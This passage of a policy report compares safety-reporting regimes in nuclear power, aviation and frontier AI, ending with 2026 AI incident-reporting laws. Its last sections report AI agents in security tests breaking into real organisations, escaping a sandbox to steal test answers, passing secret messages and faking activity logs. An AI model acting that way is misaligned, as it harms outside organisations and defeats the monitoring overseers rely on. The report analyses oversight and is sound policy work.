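The acquittals and the state's victory do not contradict NAIIC's findings about the regulator. A criminal court has to decide whether particular people should have foreseen a particular disaster, and it needs a high degree of certainty to convict them. A safety regulator can require a calculation or an inexpensive precaution based on a forecast that half the experts doubt. TEPCO's managers treated doubt about the forecast as a reason to wait, and NISA did not ask them to justify waiting.

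### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

NISA closed in September 2012, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) took over its work. The prime minister appoints the NRA's five commissioners with the Diet's consent. The NRA belongs administratively to the environment ministry, which does not promote nuclear power and cannot overrule the NRA's decisions.

The NRA meets most but not all of the criteria that NAIIC had set out for a new regulator two months earlier. The commission wanted the Diet itself to make the final choice of commissioners. It also wanted a "no-return rule" without exceptions, under which officials who join the regulator can never go back to the ministry that promotes the industry. The 2012 law contains such a rule but allowed exceptions in its first five years. The NRA's small size was another weakness. It started with about 500 employees, when the American regulator had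 about 3,000 for roughly twice as many reactors. In 2014 it absorbed a technical support agency with several hundred more.

The NRA's powers were stronger than NISA's from the start. Under standards that took effect in July 2013, companies had to bring existing reactors up to the new requirements before restarting them, so they could no longer reinforce a plant at their own pace. International House of Japan (2026) found no substantial difference between these standards and those that other countries adopted after the accident. Of the 54 reactors that existed before the accident, 15 had restarted and 17 were under review by September 2026.

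The regulator has used those powers against a company that misled it. In 2020 its reviewers noticed that Japan Atomic Power had rewritten descriptions of rock samples from beneath its Tsuruga 2 reactor, which were evidence about whether a fault there might be active. In November 2024 the NRA refused to let the reactor restart, its first refusal under the new standards.

The NRA's separation from the trade ministry has weakened in one respect. In 2023 the Diet moved the limit on reactors' operating lives from the law that the NRA administers to one that the trade ministry administers. The NRA's commissioners, who normally decide by consensus, accepted the related changes by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, who voted against, said that no new scientific or technical knowledge justified the change. The NRA still decides whether an old reactor is safe.

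### Hamaoka

The hardest test of the NRA came from Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant, which has been shut since 2011 and stands in an area where seismologists expect a great earthquake. Chubu applied to restart Unit 4 in February 2014 and Unit 3 in June 2015. Both applications depended on an estimate of the strongest shaking the plant might experience, which has the same role for earthquakes as the 15.7-metre estimate had for tsunamis. Jiji Press explained in *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) that a lower estimate reduces the cost of strengthening a plant and shortens the work.

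Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 simulated earthquakes under different conditions and used the one closest to their average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that, according to a committee of outside lawyers, Chubu's staff first picked the earthquake they wanted and then chose another 19 that would make it look average. The committee found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. Some of the selections involved nearly 30,000 data points.

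The trick is hard to detect from the finished report, because each simulation in it could be genuine and the average would be correct. To catch it, a reviewer would have to see the simulations Chubu had discarded or choose the conditions for the 20 runs. The NRA did neither before it approved Chubu's estimate. ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks* reported that the NRA approved the estimate of 1,200 gal (a unit of acceleration) in September 2023, after more than nine years of review.

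Chubu's senior managers dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). In February 2025 someone went to the NRA. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* reports that the information came through the public interest reporting system in the reactor regulation law. The first informant under that law, in 2000, had to go to the trade ministry, where officials passed his name to TEPCO. Reports now go to the NRA, which is separate from the ministry.

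The NRA began raising the matter with Chubu in May 2025. Chubu admitted the misconduct in December, the NRA suspended its review later that month, and Chubu announced the problem on 5 January 2026. The NRA took 11 months to get to a public announcement, whereas NISA had taken more than two years after the 2000 letter. The NRA then inspected Chubu's headquarters. According to Nuclear Engineering International, NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka said in July that he suspected a cover-up and felt "there was malicious intent", and the NRA ordered its staff to find out whether executives had been involved.

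The estimated start of the rigging kept moving earlier. In January the company said it had departed from its stated method since 2018 or earlier, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric HQ Inspection Starts over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026). The outside committee put the start in 2012 at the latest. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) quoted a source who thought it might have begun after an earthquake in August 2009 shook Unit 5 beyond its design limits. If that is right, the practice started under NISA and continued through the change of regulator. Staff told the committee they had felt pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart.

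The Hamaoka case looks more like Boeing's concealment from the FAA than like capture. The NRA showed no sign of wanting to help Chubu. It acted on the tip, and its chairman publicly denounced the company. Because the NRA was independent of the trade ministry, the informant had a safer place to report, but reviewers still did not have the company's raw data.

Chubu Electric faced heavier consequences than TEPCO did in 2002. On 14 September 2026 it said that it would withdraw both restart applications and that its president, Kingo Hayashi, and chairman, Satoru Katsuno, would resign. Japan's government was trying to speed up reactor restarts at the time, as Yamaguchi (2026) noted in *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors*. On 26 November the company announced action against seven former executives. It asked Katsuno, who was president when the misconduct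 occurred, to return half of six months' pay, and told a former head of its nuclear civil engineering department to return half of two years' salary, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). Chubu did not punish Hayashi, because it had not confirmed that he was directly involved.

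## Reporting systems built to keep the regulator at a distance

Japan's 2012 reform allowed the Hamaoka informant to report outside the trade ministry. The United States had separated some oversight roles decades earlier. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and a separate board investigates crashes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plant operators to call it within hours of certain events and keeps its own inspectors at every plant.

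### Why pilots did not write to the FAA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, they told their company, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

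In May 1975 the FAA set up its own reporting programme. It offered to waive discipline for people who reported promptly, unless the event involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Pilots would have been admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and few people in aviation trusted the offer. Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* attributes this to misgivings about an enforcement agency collecting such sensitive information.

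That August the FAA agreed that NASA would receive the reports instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it. NASA took part because its researchers wanted data on human error for their own research. Billings, one of the system's founders, counted 1,464 reports in its first quarter. In that time NASA sent 130 alerts about possible hazards and had replies to 108 of them, with action under way on 70.

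When NASA replaced the FAA as the receiver of reports, the industry stayed the same and the promise of leniency broadly did too, which makes the change about as close to an experiment as the history of reporting regimes offers. But NASA also promised to keep reporters' names from the FAA, and it involved unions and companies in the design through an advisory committee, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from NASA's independence alone.

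### What happens to a report

The current procedure, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe it, runs as follows:

1. The report arrives by post, through NASA's website, or as a transfer from an airline's own employee programme.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. Many of the staff are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics.
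3. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the FAA. These go with the names still attached.
4. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to whoever can fix it.
5. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up a point. NASA then returns the strip that carries the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing, and keeps no copy.
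6. Analysts classify the most useful reports and add them to a public database, without names. NASA destroys the originals.

Fewer than 20% of reports reach the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA keeps only a broad classification of the rest.

NASA's alerts are mostly about small things. In 2023 one concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, which agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. Another led the FAA to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction. NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

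Once NASA has returned the strip, no official can pass on the reporter's name the way Japanese officials passed on Kei Sugaoka's. The FAA said in 2021 that nobody had ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA. The FAA funds the programme and so is not a neutral source, but pilots and their unions would have had strong reason to publicise a leak.

### The limits on immunity

Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action, except in the case of crimes and accidents. It also waives the fine or licence suspension for a violation it discovers some other way, if the reporter meets four conditions:

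- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

Even when the FAA waives the penalty, it can still record the violation. The waiver was broader until July 1979, when the FAA narrowed it after a dispute over whether it should exist. Reynard, who directed the system, thought keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the programme, because the public also expected enforcement. He thought such a system could start without a waiver of penalties, but not without a ban on using reports as evidence.

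NASA does not decide whether a reporter deserves leniency. That question arises only if the FAA has learned of the violation independently, and the answer then depends partly on the report's date stamp. In the FAA's disclosure programmes for airlines and their employees, an official or a committee had to accept each report, so Southwest and its unions could pressure whoever made that decision.

### What NASA cannot do

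NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, and by April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, NASA expected about 126,000 reports a year and estimated that processing them would cost roughly $3 million, or $24 each.

The total overstates how many people choose to report to NASA. Airlines forward about 107,100 of those 126,000 reports from their own programmes, so about 18,900 come directly from individuals. Forwarding spreads lessons between companies, which was the purpose after TWA 514. But an employee who distrusts the airline may never file a report for it to forward, and NASA warned two decades ago that companies running their own systems might be tempted to suppress information that made them look bad.

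The sample is also skewed by occupation. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports, and mechanics sent 260. Southwest's missed crack inspections were a maintenance failure that a pilot would have had little chance of noticing. The FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends, since many events go unreported and even senior pilots misjudge how far an aircraft drops in turbulence. For example, reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when far fewer aircraft were flying because of the pandemic.

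Analysts may not check a report with anyone except the person who wrote it. NASA cannot order a repair or fine a company, and it deletes the names of companies as well as people. That suits a system meant for learning, but the public could not use the database to find an airline that was neglecting its aircraft. Wei and Heim suggest a government that wants both learning and accountability may need a separate system for each. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees.

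NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable". Reynard thought it reasonable to assume that the system had saved lives, but conceded that no one can document a non-event. There is better evidence that it has influenced rules. According to NASA, ASRS reports contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight.

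The FAA also still collects information directly from companies, and has just made more of it secret. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an order of 28 October 2026 that generally exempts safety information from public disclosure if companies and other outside participants volunteer it through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between the FAA and industry. The exemption can last indefinitely, though it does not cover suspected crimes, falsification or recklessness. NASA withholds reporters' identities but publishes much of what they report, whereas this order lets the FAA withhold the content too. The order may well bring in reports that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. But outside auditors questioned the 1,500-pound reporting threshold at Southwest, and the order will make it harder for anyone without an auditor's powers to raise such questions.

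### A separate board for accidents

The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. It was part of the Department of Transportation, which also oversees the FAA, until Congress made it fully independent in 1975. Congress separated them because a regulator that may have helped cause a crash is a poor judge of its own conduct.

The National Transportation Safety Board learned of the earlier United flight while investigating TWA 514. Its investigation of the Burbank overrun was also a check on the FAA's employee programme at Southwest. In September 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, the board recommended that the FAA re-examine how manufacturers assume pilots will respond to failures. For years, the FAA had not challenged Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an erroneous MCAS activation within four seconds.

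The board can only recommend changes. In 2025 it issued 131 new safety recommendations across all forms of transport, 14 of them urgent, according to the NTSB's *2025 Annual Report to Congress*. The FAA must reply to the recommendations it receives but may refuse them. The board also depends on manufacturers and airlines for technical help during an investigation, though its own staff write the analysis. Above all, it usually begins its work after people have died. Japan had no standing equivalent for nuclear accidents in 2011, so its parliament had to create NAIIC.

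Independence in law has not kept the board entirely free of presidential control. President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025.

### Hours to report, and inspectors at the plant

Congress created the NRC in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Japan kept those jobs in one ministry for nearly four decades longer.

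American operators have to telephone the NRC's operations centre soon after certain events, usually on a dedicated line. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets deadlines of one, four and eight hours, and it still contained all of them on 9 July 2026. The NRC has since drafted a rule that would drop some of the notifications. The main entries, with the changes listed in the NRC's *50.72 Proposed Rule*, are these:

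| Deadline | Event | Under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator declares an emergency | Stays, because the proposal covers only non-emergency events |
| 4 hours | The plant's operating limits force a shutdown | Stays |
| 4 hours | Emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or should have | Goes |
| 4 hours | The operator plans a news release, or tells another agency, about a safety matter | Goes |
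| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded | Stays, with new guidance |
| 8 hours | Something could have stopped a safety system from working | Goes |
| 8 hours | The plant loses much of its ability to assess or respond to an emergency | Goes |

An operator must also report an event it discovers up to three years afterward. In a serious emergency, the plant must start sending data from its computers directly to the NRC within an hour. The NRC has long required a fuller written report within 60 days of many events.

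The NRC normally posts these notifications on its website within a working day or so, leaving out sensitive security information, so neither the company nor a friendly official has to decide that the public should know. TEPCO had worked under much looser rules. The American rules leave less room for argument, though an operator still has to judge what counts as "seriously degraded".

The NRC also stations resident inspectors, usually at least two, at every operating plant. They are federal employees who work there full time and can go anywhere in the plant without notice. By contrast, the FAA's inspectors at Boeing rarely visited outside the first weekday shift. NRC policy has limited residents to seven years at one plant so that they don't spend their careers among the same managers. The FAA rejected a similar proposal after the Southwest case.

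American operators have not melted a reactor core since Three Mile Island in 1979, but this is weak evidence that the system works, because Japanese power companies had never melted one before March 2011.

### Davis-Besse

In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a reactor on Lake Erie in Ohio, discovered that its vessel had come close to rupturing. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle in the vessel's lid, and over several years the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding in the pressure.

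The NRC had known that the plant might have cracked nozzles. In August 2001, after operators elsewhere found dangerous cracks, it asked those with the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. Workers found the cavity in March while repairing a nozzle.

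FirstEnergy had misled the NRC. The company's staff had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the reactor lid in 2000, and in a 2006 agreement with the Justice Department it admitted that employees had made false statements about past inspections and paid $28 million. But the deception does not explain the compromise, because the NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that NRC staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

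The resident inspectors missed the damage as well. They knew of some symptoms, including rust particles that kept clogging radiation monitor filters, but did not connect them with the lid, which sits under insulation in an area that people mostly enter when the reactor is off. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found in 2004 that the NRC's inspections and ratings had given the NRC an incomplete and inaccurate picture. The NRC had been rating Davis-Besse a good performer. The notification deadlines did not help either, because an operator can report only a condition that it recognises and is willing to admit.

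The NRC had every structural advantage that the FAA's Southwest office lacked, yet it still let a company run past a safety deadline for the company's convenience. The delay lasted 47 days, compared with eight at Southwest. The company lobbied for the delay and got it, which is some of the evidence of capture that Carpenter and Moss look for. But a single decision does not show a habit, and the NRC did enforce the later date. The inspection it insisted on led to the discovery, and in 2005 it fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, its largest penalty at the time.

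### Changes since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to set fixed deadlines for its work, as Power Magazine reported. The next month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the dismissal was without cause. Ho Nieh, a former resident inspector, became chairman in January 2026. The NRC then reorganised, and Nieh said the new structure would focus on "accelerating the safe deployment of nuclear technologies".

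On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved changes to routine inspections that, together with savings from 2025 and others proposed for security, reduce inspection hours by 38%, according to the agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. In April they voted to cut the resources for security inspections by about half.

The NRC has kept its resident inspectors but dropped five of their thirteen inspection procedures, moving the most important checks from those five into other procedures. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the agency has also told inspectors since 2025 to do the minimum number of samples for each procedure, where they used to aim for a number between the minimum and the maximum.

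The NRC argues that plants have performed better since the current system began in 2000 and that the five procedures had turned up few problems. Nieh said the changes "right-size our oversight program" (NRC, 2026). Congress had also asked for greater efficiency in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, so the agency is not simply yielding to industry. Dropping checks that find nothing is sensible if the remaining checks would reveal a decline. Davis-Besse is a reason for caution, because the NRC was rating that plant highly under the same system while acid was eating through its reactor lid.

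The nuclear industry was pressing to cut the notifications before the executive order. In August 2018 its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC to abolish immediate notification of non-emergency events. The proposed rule does not go that far. An operator that found a cavity like the one at Davis-Besse would still have to report it within eight hours.

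## Who receives reports from frontier AI developers in 2026

American nuclear operators must telephone the NRC within hours of certain events. Frontier AI developers had no comparable duty anywhere in the United States until 1 January 2026, when California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect. Their reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. New York will have developers report to its financial regulator from January 2027, and the European Union has required reports to its AI Office since August 2025. Congress has passed no such law, though it has three serious bills before it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies under private agreements.

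In the summer of 2026, several companies' models broke into outsiders' computer systems during security tests. Those break-ins are the best evidence so far of how reporting works in practice.

### What California requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, counted with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Both groups must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

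- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

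A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

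Three of the four forms of reportable incident require that someone has already been harmed, so only the deception clause can cover a near miss. Lawmakers narrowed the definition to actual harm late in the process, according to a California Assembly analysis. Aviation's reporting systems, by contrast, collect mostly near misses, because those are far more common than crashes.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes a portal that takes confidential reports from developers and any member of the public. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The law gives Cal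 OES no power to enter a company or demand its records. Only the state attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking the law, for up to $1 million per violation.

Few people will see the reports. The office or the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The public cannot request them under the state's records law. From 2027, the office must send lawmakers and the governor an annual summary that combines the reports and removes names. Since only a handful of companies meet the thresholds, hiding their identities may mean leaving out most of the useful detail.

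Large developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and are also confidential.

Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must follow their own frameworks. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, but had not done so for its latest releases (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation is unproven, but the group could make it because anyone could compare OpenAI's commitment with what it had published.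 Nobody outside government can check incident reports in this way.

### Who may inform on a company

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to each person who uses it.

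The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An earlier version also covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them, according to the Assembly's analysis. Kei Sugaoka, who exposed the cracks that TEPCO had hidden, had worked for a contractor. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that critics thought late amendments had weakened the safeguards.

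The list of people an employee may safely tell includes the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, but oddly not the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the company's own reports. An employee who went to that office would again depend on the general law, which protects reports of suspected violations to a government agency but not reports of a danger that breaks no rule.

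### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026), the amendments set the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer at $500 million, the same as California's. The two states also define an incident similarly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that both definitions generally require actual harm and include a model deceiving its developer.

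The main differences are the reporting deadline and who receives the reports. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers and so has experience of examining companies. The office can make rules and must report annually. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower section, but New York's labour law already protects employees, former employees and some contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

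Illinois also adopted a frontier AI law in the summer of 2026. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) called it the strongest such framework in the country.

The European duty comes from Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. It applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

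- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A company that signs its safety chapter commits to a first report within two days for infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. It also commits to updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

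These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and The Framework (2026) listed them as already in effect while governments negotiated delays to other parts of the act. The Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

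| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer | Much the same as California's | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |
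| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Receiver | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Power to check | Reviews reports, while the attorney general can investigate and sue | Makes rules, while the attorney general can sue | Demands documents, tests models, restricts or withdraws them |
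| Who else sees reports | Lawmakers, the governor, federal and state agencies, if the state chooses | The attorney general, for enforcement | National authorities, where appropriate |
| Published | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual report | No incident reports |
| Informants | Special protection for risk staff, general law for other employees | General labour law | EU whistleblower directive, which includes contractors and former staff, and a confidential AI Office channel |

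### The break-ins that Anthropic found

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the findings from 141,006 test runs.

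Each test asked a Claude model to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it was using, the model did have access. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, since it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Three different models then attacked real organisations:

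- **Claude Opus 4.7** went after a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One of them was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to go further into that company's systems.
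- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Nobody seems to have understood these events when they happened. PyPI's automated defences removed the package, but the registry learned what was behind it only when Anthropic contacted it. The first two affected organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had been watching the tests closely enough, and the earliest of the three incidents happened in April.

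Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, identified the three incidents the next day, and told Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. Its account, published on 30 July, mentions no public authority among those it notified and no law that required it to tell anyone. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic cases. The statute supports this, because nobody was killed or injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models were not deceiving Anthropic. The European duty might have come closer to covering them, since the code has a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Whether it applied would depend on how serious the Commission considered the harm and whether the duty covered models still in testing, as the research model was.

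So the public learned of the break-ins because Anthropic chose to look for them and publish what it found. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, much as a NASA alert prompts one airport to check for a hazard found at another, but no authority passed the warning along.

Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the company realised that it had missed another set of tests with internet access. These contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September and explained that, to save time, it had used an AI agent to search the transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases. TEPCO's first search of its own records was incomplete too, and it searched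 again only after a minister ordered it to. Anthropic corrected itself within weeks and without an order, though it found the gap while preparing for an outside reviewer.

Its explanation changed too. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. A month later Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that the targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The September assessment judged the behaviour misaligned. A company under a 15-day deadline would have filed the July explanation. California lets developers amend a report when they learn more but does not require it, while the European code requires regular updates.

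### The case that UK testers reported

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. AI agents in the test had been acting against real people and organisations. The institute declared an incident, contained it within about an hour, and later traced 19 unsanctioned actions to 10 of 122 test runs. According to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), the activity had begun on 25 July, the attempts had failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm.

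This case is separate from Anthropic's four, although Claude Mythos 5 was one of the models involved. The testers worked for a government and had deliberately given the agents internet access. Pinsent Masons reported that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. It also reported that the institute briefed authorities the same day, including the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. The institute published its findings on 4 August.

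The British government heard within a day of the institute's discovery, while Anthropic told the public six days after its own. Both were fast compared with the older cases. The British authorities heard sooner partly because the organisation that made the mistake belonged to the government and had a security team watching its network. The episode is not evidence that a private company would have told them as quickly.

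### Why California received no report from OpenAI

OpenAI's case was more serious. Its agents exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, another research nonprofit, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents discovered a hidden message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to Mission Local, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

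On 10 August a committee of the California Assembly asked state officials about the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. According to KQED, the law did not apply because it requires reports only of incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

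Neither reason quite fits the text. The deception clause does not require that anyone was harmed. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to that clause, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Agents that fake their own logs look very much like a model using deception to subvert its developer's monitoring. The remaining question is whether this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law does not define. Snow's reading is defensible, but so is the opposite one, and the company is the first to decide whether it has anything to report.

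Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The office's spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable, since an office notified of every phishing email would soon stop reading the notices, but a threshold that excludes an escape by hundreds of agents is harder to defend.

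Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, and its list of reportable incidents included a model acting on its own initiative. But an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm to be reportable, so the same argument might have followed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. After the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

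California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stronger powers than the office that receives the reports. He opened an investigation in September, and at the start of October Duball reported, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that he had subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security and risks. By then Reuters had linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Bonta is seeking facts that OpenAI might have had to report in the summer under a law with a lower reporting threshold. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argued that California's choices in implementing its law would affect AI governance well beyond the state. By 1 January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.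 This review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Three bills in Congress

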